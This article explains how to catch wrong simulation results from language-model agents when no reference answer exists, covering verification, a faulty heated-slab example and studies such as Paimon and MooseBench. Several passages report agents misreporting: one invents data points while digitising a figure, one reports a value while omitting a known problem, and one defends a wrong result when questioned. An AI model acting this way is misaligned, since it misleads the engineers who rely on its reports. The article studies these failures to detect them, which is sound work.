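# Detecting wrong results from language-model agents in scientific computing when no reference answer exists

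## What does it mean for a computed result to have no reference?

Engineers and scientists use computer simulation to predict how a physical system will behave, such as how hot a component will run, how much drag a car body produces, or whether a vessel survives an accident. Agents, which are language models that act through tools, now do some of this work. An agent can write the code for a simulation, run the program that solves the equations, read the output and report a number. Sometimes a reference answer exists, meaning an independently established correct value to compare that number with. Most of the results people want have no reference answer, because people have little reason to compute a value they already know. To catch a wrong result without one, people have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the code, the laws of physics, how the answer changes with the inputs, or the opinion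 of a second model or a person.

### What a simulation consists of

*Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), divides a simulation into input data (geometry, material properties, loads), a mathematical model (often a differential equation) and output data (such as a temperature or a deflection). A slab that generates its own heat, such as a plate carrying an electric current, is about the simplest example with all three parts.

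The slab is L = 0.1 m thick. It conducts heat with a conductivity k = 20 W/(m K), generates heat uniformly at q = 200,000 W/m³, and has both faces at 300 K. Heat flows only through the thickness, and nothing changes with time. The quantity wanted is how much hotter the middle is than the faces. Together these statements form the specification, the full statement of the problem to be solved. The equation says that conduction carries away exactly the heat that each thin layer generates:

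k d²T/dx² + q = 0, with T = 300 K at x = 0 and at x = L.

A computer usually cannot solve such an equation directly, so the simulation replaces the continuous slab with a mesh, a finite set of points or cells. Dividing the slab into ten 1 cm layers gives nine interior points with unknown temperatures. Replacing the second derivative with differences between neighbouring points gives a rule for each interior point. Its temperature must equal the average of its two neighbours' temperatures plus qh²/(2k), where h is the spacing between points. Here the added term is 0.5 K. A program called the solver finds nine temperatures that satisfy all nine rules at once. Industrial simulations may have millions of unknowns, and the solver approaches the solution in repeated passes. The last step extracts a derived quantity from the computed field, here the centre temperature minus 300 K.

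This problem also yields to pencil and paper. Integrating twice and fitting the two face temperatures gives

T(x) = 300 K + q x(L − x)/(2k).

At x = L/2 the rise is qL²/(8k) = 200,000 × 0.01/160 = 12.5 K. The heat leaving each face is k times the temperature gradient there, or qL/2 = 10,000 W/m². The nine computed temperatures lie exactly on this curve because it is a parabola. On most problems the solution on a finite mesh would differ from the exact solution, and that difference is the discretisation error.

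### What the agent does

In the systems that Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, survey, the agent takes the engineer's seat at the simulation software, from building the model to reading off the results. Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CFD Forge*, give a finer breakdown for fluid flow. Their language model turns a plain-language request into a case specification, reviews the mesh, diagnoses each finished run, proposes what to do next and writes the summary. OpenFOAM, an open-source flow solver, does the calculation itself. The arithmetic is therefore in the hands of ordinary software, and the model's own contribution comes before it and after it, in stating the problem and in interpreting the output. (Some agents write the solver as well, which gives them one more place to go wrong.)

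Errors can enter through the problem statement. Lei and colleagues give an example in which a request to model a cube under compression specified no dimensions, material or load. The language model immediately returned a 193-line script that assumed a 10 mm cube, the stiffness of steel, a compression of 0.5 mm and a bottom face fixed in every direction. A careful engineer might have picked the same values but would have asked or written the assumptions down. Someone who reads only the final stress cannot tell that the language model supplied most of the problem's details.

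### Why nobody has the answer

Researchers tend to test agents on problems with known answers. According to Oza and colleagues, evaluations of earlier OpenFOAM agents mainly measured whether a case ran and how closely its settings or computed fields matched a reference. Such scores describe average performance on solved problems, so an engineer cannot tell from them whether a particular new result is right.

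New results lack references for practical reasons, such as the absence of a physical test or an analytical solution. ASME's list of uses for simulation includes designing new systems and assessing safety in accident conditions that nobody can test. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies published before 2013, mentions nuclear weapons simulations, which replace field tests that cannot take place. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) explains that numerical modelling exists to go beyond the available analytical solutions. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) notes that comparing an agent's simulation with precomputed solutions is of no use for a novel scenario.

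Software engineers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is a person or mechanism that can decide whether a program's output is correct. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, challenged the usual assumption that testers have one. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if deciding whether the output is correct would take an extraordinary amount of effort. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the problem as distinguishing the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour, and note that without an automated oracle a human has to do this.

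Weyuker's second condition matters a good deal for agents. An expert could often rebuild a simulation from scratch and compare the results, but that would take the labour the agent was meant to save. If the results disagreed, the expert still would not know which was right. Kanewala and Bieman cite a comparison in which several programs written for geoscientists produced reasonable but essentially different results. At most one of the programs could have been correct, and users could not identify it by plausibility alone.

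### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish between verifying a simulation and validating it. Verification means checking that the solver solved the stated equations correctly, while validation means checking that those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. For the slab, verification concerns whether 12.5 K follows from the specification. Validation concerns whether a real plate has uniform heating and faces that stay at 300 K, which computation cannot reveal.

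Kanewala and Bieman describe scientists who confused verification with validation. The scientists believed that they had to modify the physics model or develop a new algorithm, but later found that small faults in the code were to blame. If they had verified the code first, they would have had no reason to change the physics.

ASME divides verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification tests whether the program implements the mathematical model correctly, and it requires a problem with a known solution. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in the application of interest, where the exact solution is unknown, so it produces an uncertainty band with some degree of confidence. A widely used solver may have passed code verification years ago, but an input file that an agent has just written has no comparable history of testing.

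Validation depends on measurements. ASME distinguishes the conditions under which experiments have tested a model from those in which people intend to use it, which may extend well outside the tested range. The NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, a NASA-hosted guide for flow simulation, uses the term "prediction" for applying a code beyond its region of validity. New designs often fall outside that region.

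Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* that the traditional checks, verification and validation, both assume that the input file states the intended equations. That was a fair assumption, though not a safe one, when the same engineer chose the equations and typed them. When a person specifies the problem and an agent writes the file, the run can solve the equations in the file perfectly and still not solve the problem the person intended.

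Oreskes and colleagues object to the word "verification" because they take it to mean establishing truth. They argue that nobody can establish the truth of a model of a natural system, because its inputs are never completely known and more than one model can produce the same output. They do accept that purely mathematical components can be verified. They mainly criticize the claim that a model of groundwater or climate reflects reality, and the engineering definitions require less than that. One part of their objection still fully applies to a new engineering result. Reproducing an analytical solution gives no evidence about how a code performs beyond the range of that solution.

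### Why a pass is weaker than a failure

Most checks that work without a reference answer test a necessary condition, which is something that must hold if the result is right. For the slab, one such condition is energy conservation. Each square metre generates qL = 20,000 W, and in a steady state the same amount has to leave through the two faces. The University of Waterloo's *ME 353 Heat Transfer 1*, a set of worked course problems, uses this calculation to check its solution of the heated wall. If a result has only 15,000 W/m² leaving, it must contain an error. One with 20,000 W/m² may be right, but the balance does not include the conductivity, so a run with the wrong conductivity would also pass.

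Oreskes and colleagues trace the asymmetry to elementary logic. Suppose an author promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home cannot conclude that it is raining, because the author may have stayed in for another reason. Treating a match as proof is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise describe rules for how outputs must change with inputs as necessary conditions whose violation indicates a fault. In simulation, the most familiar weak signal is that the solver finished or converged. Song and colleagues note that this shows that a system of equations was solved, but not that it was the intended one.

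Errors can also cancel. If an agent doubles both the heat source and the conductivity of the slab, the mid-plane temperature rise is still 12.5 K. The run would pass even a comparison with the true temperature rise, although the heat leaving each face is now twice what it should be.

Passing a check is still evidence that a result is right. In an invented example, 40 of 100 results are wrong, and a check passes all the right ones and half of the wrong ones. Of the 80 results that pass, 60 are right, so a pass raises the chance that a result is right from 60% to 75%. A second check of the same strength raises it to about 86% if its misses are independent of the first check's, but adds nothing if it misses the same 20 wrong results. Oreskes and colleagues similarly say that a model is more likely to be sound when the observations confirming it are more numerous and diverse.

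A check that shares a mistake with the thing it tests is unlikely to reveal that mistake. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, describes a test that wrote values into an array and read them back. The multiplication instruction used to compute the array index was broken, but the test kept passing because writing and reading used the same wrong formula.

### Accepted, rejected, undecided

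A check can pass a wrong result (a false accept) or flag a right one (a false alarm), perhaps because its tolerance is too tight or it contains a bug. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors the miss and the false alarm, and concludes that an oracle is better understood as a decision aid than as an authority. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, but a false accept is more serious because the wrong result goes into the design, or back to the agent as grounds for its next step. *TinyMonOS* therefore calls a false pass "the most dangerous output an oracle can produce".

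A check that can only accept or reject has to report something untrue when it cannot reach a conclusion. Oza and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: accept, reject and inconclusive. Fixed code, never the language model, issues the verdict that closes a run. In one session, the request was to determine whether a result for supersonic flow over a step depended on the mesh. The model refined the mesh and proposed acceptance after both solutions passed their checks. The code returned inconclusive because nobody had set a limit on how much change between meshes was tolerable. Song and colleagues use a similar scheme for single items in an input file, which their program classifies as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The program never reports a file as satisfied if it contains an object the program cannot interpret.

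A check that always returned "undecided" would never commit a false accept or raise a false alarm, but it would be useless. To judge a check, we need to know how often it decides as well as how often it errs.

### The slab with three faults

Suppose an agent receives the slab specification and makes one mistake. Three versions of that mistake are enough to distinguish many kinds of check.

| Version | Largest departure from 300 K | Heat leaving the left face | Heat leaving the right face |
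|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +12.5 K, mid-plane | 10,000 W/m² | 10,000 W/m² |
| Source with the wrong sign | −12.5 K, mid-plane | −10,000 W/m² | −10,000 W/m² |
| Conductivity entered as 10 | +25 K, mid-plane | 10,000 W/m² | 10,000 W/m² |
| Left face insulated | +50 K, left face | 0 | 20,000 W/m² |

With the wrong sign, the slab absorbs heat instead of generating it. The middle is colder than the faces and heat flows inwards, as the minus signs in the table show. Anyone who remembers that the slab should generate heat will find this odd, but a program that checks only the size of the temperature difference would not detect it.

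Halving the conductivity doubles the temperature rise but doesn't change the heat flows. A rise of 25 K looks as reasonable as one of 12.5 K, and some other material could have a conductivity of 10 W/(m K).

An agent can insulate one face by mistake if it omits a single line. In MOOSE, the simulation platform that Song and colleagues study, a boundary with no stated condition defaults to zero heat flow in a problem of this kind. All the heat must then leave through the other face. Yovanovich, who wrote the Waterloo problems, solves this case too. With x measured from the insulated face, the temperature is 300 K + q(L² − x²)/(2k). The temperature rise at the insulated face is qL²/(2k) = 50 K, four times the correct maximum, and the mid-plane is 37.5 K above the cold face.

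All three mistakes are silent errors, meaning that the solver can finish without a warning and give a plausible result. The example uses a slab with an exact answer so that we can tell which checks detect which mistakes. The checks must work without using the 12.5 K answer, as they would have to for a turbine blade whose temperature nobody has yet calculated or measured.

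## How do agents produce wrong results that look right?

The three faulty slabs contained mistakes in the equation, a material value and a boundary condition. Agents also make mistakes elsewhere, from reading the request to analysing the output. The table gives one slab example for each place an error can enter. In every example, the correct rise is 12.5 K and the program finishes normally.

| Where the error enters | What the agent does | Reported rise |
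|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Takes 0.1 m to be half the thickness | 50 K |
| Equation or coefficient | Enters a conductivity of 10 | 25 K |
| Mesh or time step | Uses three layers, which puts no mesh point at mid-plane, and reports the hottest point | 11.1 K |
| Stopping the run | Stops the solver after 20 passes | 7.8 K |
| Post-processing | Reports the average rise across the slab | 8.3 K |
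| Input data | Invents a conductivity of 15 because the request omits it | 16.7 K |

The 20-pass figure is for a simple solver that starts at 300 K everywhere and applies the neighbour-averaging rule to all interior points once per pass. None of the six results would look absurd for a heated plate.

### Where real errors have entered

Agents often start from an existing example and can keep details of it that conflict with the request. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, asked an agent to simulate flow past an off-centre cylinder. The agent found a similar OpenFOAM tutorial and reused its mesh without moving the cylinder to the requested position. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a related failure in which a language model combines valid components into the wrong setup, for instance by assigning an acceptable material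 to the wrong region. Checking each component separately would not reveal this error.

A simulation can solve the wrong equation and still produce a plausible result. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), Chiang and He describe how a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude models to simulate graphene growing from methane in a tube furnace. The gas warms from 300 K to 1273 K, so its density falls about fourfold, and the methane equation has to include that density. Without guidance from the literature, both assistants left it out. The simulation still converged and showed methane depleted around the copper substrate, where a real surface reaction would consume it.

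Numerical errors also persisted. GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. The check at that stage covered only the shape of the flow, and the error survived 13 more prompts. In a later simulation, Claude inverted a formula for gas density, which made graphene cover the surface about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it with an argument about reaction and transport rates, and elaborated when pressed. The researcher found the faults by auditing the code by hand. A single project can't establish an error rate, but this one shows how an agent's explanation can make a wrong result seem more credible.

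Some errors produce a message that helps an agent fix them, but others, such as mesh errors, can produce none. One of the agents that Xiao and colleagues tested named a gas mixture type that its version of OpenFOAM did not support. The log listed the supported type, and the agent switched to it. In two of four obstacle-flow cases, however, an agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.1 made a mesh that did not contain the obstacle. The solver reported no error because flow through an empty channel is also a solvable problem. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar errors in quantum physics, where agents kept too few terms in their approximations and the code still ran without exceptions.

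A run can also end too soon without failing. *EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a steady-flow case that should have run for 500 iterations, but a convergence test left over from a tutorial stopped it after 145. The solver exited normally. The flow may have been close to settled, since it had passed the test, but part of the requested output was missing.

Analysis after the run can distort the results of a sound calculation. In another case from Yin and colleagues, the agent had saved heat flows every 50 seconds and temperatures every second. The 50-second records gave a heat imbalance of 1.6%, while one-second records over the same period gave 0.6%. In the quantum study, an agent produced a phase diagram that looked complete, but nearly every point was labeled "Unknown/Error".

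### Errors copied from a paper, and data that never existed

Bhave, Simon and colleagues used agents at Idaho National Laboratory to add two test cases to TMAP8 (*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, 2026). The program simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors.

In one case, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to implement a published model of tritium leaving an irradiated ceramic. Radiation creates defects that trap tritium, and heating removes the defects and frees the tritium. The agent left out the term for this removal, as the source paper had done. The resulting model held too much trapped tritium and responded wrongly to the removal of defects. Human review and extensive testing exposed the omission after automated checks alone had missed it. A reviewer who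 only compared the code with the paper could also have missed it, because both lacked the term.

The other case had no published model, so the agent, running on ChatGPT 5.4, had to build one and compare it with measurements that were available only as curves in a figure. When asked to convert the curves into numbers, the agent captured some of the trends, ignored some data points and made up others. It expressed no doubt about the result, and the developers eventually digitised the figure by hand. Invented measurements are particularly harmful because people may adjust a correct model to fit them.

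### Benign, loud and silent errors in Paimon

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors occurred in one kind of work. They built Paimon, a system of agents that sets up, runs and analyses simulations of moving atoms, and classified its errors by their consequences.

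A benign error departs from the instructions without seriously affecting the result. A loud error crashes the run or gives an obviously unphysical result. A silent error gives a wrong result that looks right, as in the three faulty slabs. Park and colleagues illustrate all three with the time step, the interval by which the simulation advances the atoms. If the request specifies 2 femtoseconds (1 fs is 10⁻¹⁵ s) and the agent uses 1 fs, the simulation takes longer but remains valid. With 10 fs, it crashes immediately. With 3 fs, the most dangerous of these values, it finishes but its thermodynamics are wrong.

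A language model can write a correct script on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, so the researchers repeated each prompt to collect 100 scripts for each task and configuration, or 50 with the strongest models. The three tasks were tracking the drift of lithium ions in a liquid electrolyte, recording heat flow to obtain a thermal conductivity, and depositing copper on a surface. A language model graded every script against fixed yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the time step was 1 fs. Three human experts, who had not seen the criteria, also graded 50 of the scripts, five from each combination, by running the simulations. Their grades matched the automatic ones on all 50.

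The basic agent ran on GPT-5-mini and could search the manual for LAMMPS, the simulation program. A dry run in LAMMPS caught syntax errors before submission, so the remaining errors were either silent or appeared only during the simulation. The researchers then added an annotator and a critic, both running on the larger GPT-5. The annotator marked the passages in the retrieved manual page that mattered for the task, and the critic reviewed the agent's work before the simulation could start.

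On the lithium task, every failed script from the basic agent misused the same LAMMPS option, which subtracted the average motion of the selected atoms instead of that of the whole system. LAMMPS accepts the option, and all five of the basic agent's scripts that the experts graded contained silent errors. The annotator raised the pass rate on this task from 1% to 66%.

On the conductivity task, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72% with the annotator and to 95% with the critic. The agent had often omitted an option that the heat-flow calculation needs, and the critic found the omission by comparing the script with the manual. On the harder copper task, the pass rate rose from 0% to 19% with the annotator, 34% with the critic and 64% when GPT-5.4 replaced all the models. The main obstacle was a restriction described on a manual page that an agent would not naturally consult, and the annotator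 read only one page at a time. Violating the restriction caused an obvious error.

The critic consisted of two GPT-5 reviewers, each of which read the agent's full working record and voted Pass, Concern, Reject or Malicious. Malicious meant that the agent knew it had failed and fabricated results to get past the checks, and one such vote failed the task. One Reject vote, or Concern votes from more than half the reviewers, sent the work back with comments. With only two reviewers, a single Concern vote was therefore not enough to stop a script.

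Park and colleagues also tested the whole workflow for calculating how fast lithium diffuses. To save computing time, they first supplied precomputed simulation results whenever the agents passed a checkpoint. Without the critic, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage reported a wrong value within a factor of two of the right one. Adding the critic cut that share to 7.5%. Errors of that size are hard to spot without a reference answer.

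The team then ran 30 complete simulations with the critic in place. Twenty-two had no errors, four had benign errors, four had silent errors and none had loud errors. Four in 30 is compatible with a true silent-error rate of about 5% to 30%. In one of the silent cases, the data fitted the expected straight line too poorly, and the written procedure called for a longer simulation. The agent reported the value anyway and did not mention the problem. In three other runs it also reported a value too early, but the researchers counted those errors as benign because it included a sentence warning the user.

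For comparison, a single GPT-5 agent with the same tools and instructions produced 17 acceptable runs, one loud error and 12 silent errors. The researchers caution that a single agent could do better than this.

### What a build-and-run check lets through

Factory simulations show the same pattern with newer language models. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to build simulation models of machines, buffers, vehicles and workers from written descriptions. In most experiments, each simulation model had to pass a gate, an automatic check that it could be built and could complete a short run without an error or a standstill. The researchers then compared its output with a reference model's.

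Of 243 attempts, 207 produced valid models and six ended when the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process. The other 30 were silent errors, and the gate stopped none of them.

| Silent error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Worker counted as busy during a break | 15 |
| Doubled demand doubled again | 9 |
| Wrong time unit | 3 |
| Priority rule added that the task did not contain | 2 |
| Forklift handling modelled differently from the description | 1 |

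The agents that made the break error had stopped the machines for the break but not the worker. A part left on a machine during the break kept its worker assigned to it, so the worker appeared to be busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. Throughput and queue lengths were correct, so an engineer checking only those would have had no reason to suspect an error. The doubled demand came from the ambiguous phrase "demand has doubled" in a request whose starting model already included the increase. All nine attempts at that task doubled it again.

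The researchers also planted 45 faults in correct models to test the gate. It rejected four of the faulty models, all because a missing connection stopped the production line. Models with wrong routes, units or capacities still ran.

The researchers then wrote eight checks on the models' behaviour, such as whether the number of parts balanced and whether anyone worked at a stopped machine. These flagged 16 of the 30 silent errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models. Fifteen of the 16 were the break error, which the researchers already knew about when they wrote the checks. The other was a model with the wrong time unit, flagged as a side effect of the short test run. The 14 models that the checks missed were internally consistent but answered a different question from the one asked.

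Comparison with a reference model detected 32 of the 45 planted faults, but a reference can be wrong too. In a larger test, agents rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop. Three versions written independently in Python were all about 6% slower than the original. The researchers traced the gap to an error in the original, built by experts, which had reserved the wrong crane. After they corrected the original and the specification, nine new agent-built models agreed with the corrected original to within 0.4%.

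### Why a finished run counted as success

A script can check whether a solver reached the end of a run on any problem with almost no effort, but judging the answer requires a reference, which an expert has to build. Completion was also a useful measure when agents rarely finished a run. *CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted directly without an agent system, produced a working OpenFOAM case on only about 6% of its basic problems.

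Some test sets for simulation agents still judge success only by whether the simulation runs. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) lists two that do this, ChatCFD with 315 cases and MCP-SIM with 12. Xiao and colleagues compared their tutorial-based cases with reference solutions, but for the obstacle flows computed with GPT-5.2, they relied on completed runs and reasonable-looking flow patterns, which a simulation with a silent error can also produce.

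Somasekharan and colleagues scored execution and accuracy separately. Their best agent system in 2025 completed 83.6% of the basic OpenFOAM cases but got only 33.6% of them right, meaning a normalised squared error of at most 10%. About 60% of the completed runs were therefore wrong or only partly right.

In November 2026, Yin and colleagues published results for four agent systems on all 126 FoamBench cases and on 100 harder cases of their own. They accepted a result only if the run finished, the numerical behaviour was sound and the requested quantities met their criteria.

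| System | FoamBench, finished | FoamBench, acceptable | Harder set, finished | Harder set, acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyFoam | 97.6% | 41.3% | 72% | 6% |
| Foam-Agent | 59.5% | 4.0% | 27% | 0% |
| ChatCFD | 34.9% | 16.7% | 13% | 0% |
| MetaOpenFOAM 2.0 | 28.6% | 4.8% | 8% | 0% |

Foam-Agent finished far more FoamBench cases than ChatCFD but had fewer acceptable results, so ranking the two by completion would put the worse one first. Even for EasyFoam, 71 of the 123 finished FoamBench runs were unacceptable, again nearly 60%, although the criteria differ from those of 2025. Doubling the permitted error added few acceptable results for the three older systems. All four systems ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the table does not show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

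### What stronger models change

Stronger models make fewer of these errors. Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on four obstacle flows, and it produced usable meshes for all of them, including those where MiniMax-M2.1 had left out the obstacle. In the Paimon copper task, GPT-5.4 was better at combining information from separate manual pages, and the experts found no silent errors in the five scripts they graded.

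But a better model is also better at getting a run to finish. Agents usually repair a simulation by reading error messages and trying again until the messages stop. This removes the errors that produce messages but gives the agent no reason to look for silent ones, so a growing share of the remaining failures is silent. In the factory study, every failure that did not come from a processing limit was silent.

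Some errors also come from missing or misleading information, which a more capable model cannot simply work out. The source paper for the tritium model omitted a term, and the factory request did not make clear that the starting model already included the extra demand. A model could notice the ambiguity and ask, but in the factory study no person was there to answer, and none of the agents asked a question. Opus and Sonnet both made the break error, and their overall success rates on the same 54 attempts, 46 and 43, were too close to show which model did better.

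Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each stage right 98% of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes five stages correctly in 90% of runs but twenty stages in only 67%. Park and colleagues found that the share of correct runs fell from stage to stage. They expect better models to let agents do longer tasks reliably, but not to remove the problem.

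## Does the code describe the problem that was asked?

Each of the three faulty slabs differs from the specification in one item of the input file, so a careful reader could find the fault before the solver starts. For some errors, reading the input is the only check that works, as Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira concluded about the factory models with a wrong time unit or a demand that was doubled twice.

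Checking an input file by hand takes time and a good knowledge of the software. Song and colleagues automated the comparison for MOOSE. Their verifier works out which equations an input file contains and compares them with the intended ones. It doesn't run the solver, and it doesn't use a language model to decide whether the equations match.

### From an input file back to equations

MOOSE uses the finite element method, which multiplies the equation by a test function ψ and integrates over the whole slab. After integration by parts, the heat equation becomes

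∫ k (dT/dx)(dψ/dx) dx − ∫ q ψ dx − [k (dT/dx) ψ] = 0,

where the bracket means the value at x = L minus the value at x = 0. The solution must satisfy this "weak form" for every permitted ψ. The first integral represents conduction, the second the heat source, and the bracket the heat crossing the faces.

A MOOSE input file is essentially a list of objects, each of which adds one known piece to this equation. A HeatConduction object adds the first integral, and a HeatSource object adds the second. Two DirichletBC objects hold the faces at 300 K, and the bracket vanishes there because ψ is zero wherever the temperature is fixed. If the file has no object for the left face, MOOSE leaves out the bracket there, which is why one missing object insulates the slab on that side.

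Since the equation is the sum of these pieces, a program can recover it by reading through the list. The verifier looks up each object in a table of known types and follows references to material properties to find the coefficients. It collects the results in what Song and colleagues call a physics contract. The contract contains the terms of the equations, the boundary and initial conditions, whether the problem is steady or changes with time, the domain and time span, and a list of anything the program could not interpret. For each term, it records the variable, the coefficient, the other variables the term depends on and the region where it acts.

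The contracts for the slab are short enough to set side by side.

| Item | Specification | Wrong sign | Conductivity 10 | Left face insulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction coefficient, W/(m K) | 20 | 20 | **10** | 20 |
| Heat source, W/m³ | 200,000 | **−200,000** | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Left face | 300 K | 300 K | 300 K | **no condition** |
| Right face | 300 K | 300 K | 300 K | 300 K |
| Time | steady | steady | steady | steady |
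| Domain | 0 to 0.1 m | 0 to 0.1 m | 0 to 0.1 m | 0 to 0.1 m |

Every fault changes one item. The verifier would flag all three without computing a single temperature.

### Comparing two contracts

Two files can look different and still describe the same problem. A slab with two conduction objects, with coefficients of 12 and 8, behaves exactly like a slab with one coefficient of 20. The verifier therefore puts both contracts into a standard form first. It adds up such split terms, drops zero-flow conditions that MOOSE would apply anyway, and ignores the starting guess in a steady problem. (In a nonlinear problem with several solutions the starting guess can decide which one the solver finds, so this last rule can hide a real difference.)

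The verifier then pairs each item in the specification with one in the file. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million. An item without a partner counts as missing or extra, and therefore as violated. The verdict is unresolved if the verifier cannot recover a value, for instance because a coefficient comes from a tabulated function. It is also unresolved if the two formulas are written differently, since the verifier does not try to prove them equal.

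Song and colleagues tested the verifier on MooseBench, their set of 220 simulation requests in plain technical language, each with an input file written by an expert. The problems range from heat conduction to plastic deformation and flow in porous rock. They first rewrote the expert files in ways that should not change the problem, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting a term. The verifier accepted all 962 rewrites. A simpler program that compared objects and parameter values directly flagged 742 of them, too many false alarms to be useful.

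They then planted 1,313 changes that should matter, including doubled coefficients, deleted terms and boundary conditions of the wrong type. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286 and left nine unresolved, and in the other 18 cases the deletion left no equation to reconstruct.

The expert contracts come from the same reconstruction program as the contracts under test, so a mistake in that program's table of object types could affect both and go undetected. Song and colleagues therefore also solved a sample in MOOSE, which doesn't use the table. All 77 rewritten files gave the same solution as before, and 75 of 80 comparable files with planted changes gave a different one.

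All the planted changes were to items that a contract records. The verifier doesn't check the mesh, the convergence of the solver or the coordinate system. It would catch the earlier slab error in which the agent took 0.1 m for half the thickness, because the domain would be 0.2 m long. It would miss the three-layer mesh and the solver that stopped after 20 passes, because those are errors of numerical accuracy. It would also pass the run that reported an average instead of the mid-plane rise, because the contract doesn't record which quantity was wanted.

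### What MooseBench found

Three language models each wrote one input file per request, in a single attempt. Song and colleagues counted a file as runnable if MOOSE exited normally, started solving before the first error, or reported no error within two seconds. In a second experiment, the models wrote their own specification before writing the file. The percentages in the table are shares of the runnable files.

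| Model | Runnable, of 220 | All satisfied | Unresolved items only | At least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 27 | 59 (41%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 33 | 13 | 66 (59%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 30 | 6 | 55 (60%) |
| GPT-5.4, specification first | 132 | 39 | 18 | 75 (57%) |
| GPT-6 Luna, specification first | 110 | 29 | 8 | 73 (66%) |
| GPT-6 Sol, specification first | 143 | 37 | 9 | 97 (68%) |
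| GPT-6.1 Terra, specification first | 133 | 75 | 18 | 40 (30%) |

Writing the specification first hardly changed GPT-5.4's rate of violations. More of its files ran, possibly because fixed code also corrected object and parameter names in the second experiment. Of the 180 violating files from the first experiment, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition, so the slab's faults are common ones.

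These rates probably overstate the errors of a well-equipped agent in late 2026, because Song and colleagues ran the GPT models with reasoning effort set to none and didn't let any model consult documentation or run its file before submitting it.

The researchers tried to solve the first experiment's 294 files for 98 of the requests and compare the results with the expert solutions. Of these files, 120 finished and allowed a comparison. The solution was more than 1% off in 56 of the 63 files with a violation and in six of the 48 that satisfied every item. In the files with a violation, the typical error was about twice the size of the correct solution, which is what a reversed sign produces.

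Two of the six satisfied files were exceptions, off by about 100%. They contained the right equations, but their meshes and those of the expert files were too coarse for a reaction layer about 0.3 mm wide, so neither set of solutions was reliable. One violating file was a false alarm because the model had rewritten a stretched bar as an equivalent diffusion problem, which the verifier didn't recognise. The 1% threshold also applies to the whole computed field, where a small difference can mean a large error in the quantity wanted. In the slab, for example, a conductivity of 10 changes the temperatures in kelvin by only about 3% but doubles the temperature rise.

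Song and colleagues found that experts had given 38 reaction terms the wrong sign in 34 of the reference files, and corrected the signs before computing these results. Without the corrections, the verifier would have flagged a correct file for disagreeing with the reference.

### When the specification itself is wrong

An agent with a new request has no expert contract to check its code against. In an automated system, a language model usually has to turn the request into a specification. Song and colleagues tested what happens when a model uses the verifier to check its code against its own reading of the request.

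Seven models each extracted a contract, wrote an input file and then had one chance to revise it. The researchers repeated the revision from the same first draft with different feedback. In one version the model received only an instruction to check its work, and in another it received the verifier's report, which listed every disagreement between the file and the extracted contract. The score is the share of items that satisfy the expert contract, weighted by seriousness, where 1 is perfect.

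| Model | First draft | Self-check, own specification | Report, own specification | Self-check, corrected specification | Report, corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.826 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.607 | 0.664 | 0.711 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.715 | 0.780 | 0.792 |

For these three models the report made the code worse than the first draft. It helped GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B more than the self-check did, and for the other two models the difference was too small to be sure of. The harm usually began with a mistake in the extracted contract, which led the report to list correct code as a violation and the model to edit the code to match. This accounts for 28 of the 35 cases in which GPT-5.4 mini ended with worse code than its first draft. Slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the report than after the self-check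 (143 against 138), so a test of whether the files ran would have favoured the worse edits.

In the slab problem, for example, a model could misread 0.1 m as half the thickness and write a domain of 0.2 m into its contract, but still build a correct 0.1 m mesh. The verifier would then report a violation, the model would double the thickness, and the correct result of 12.5 K would become 50 K.

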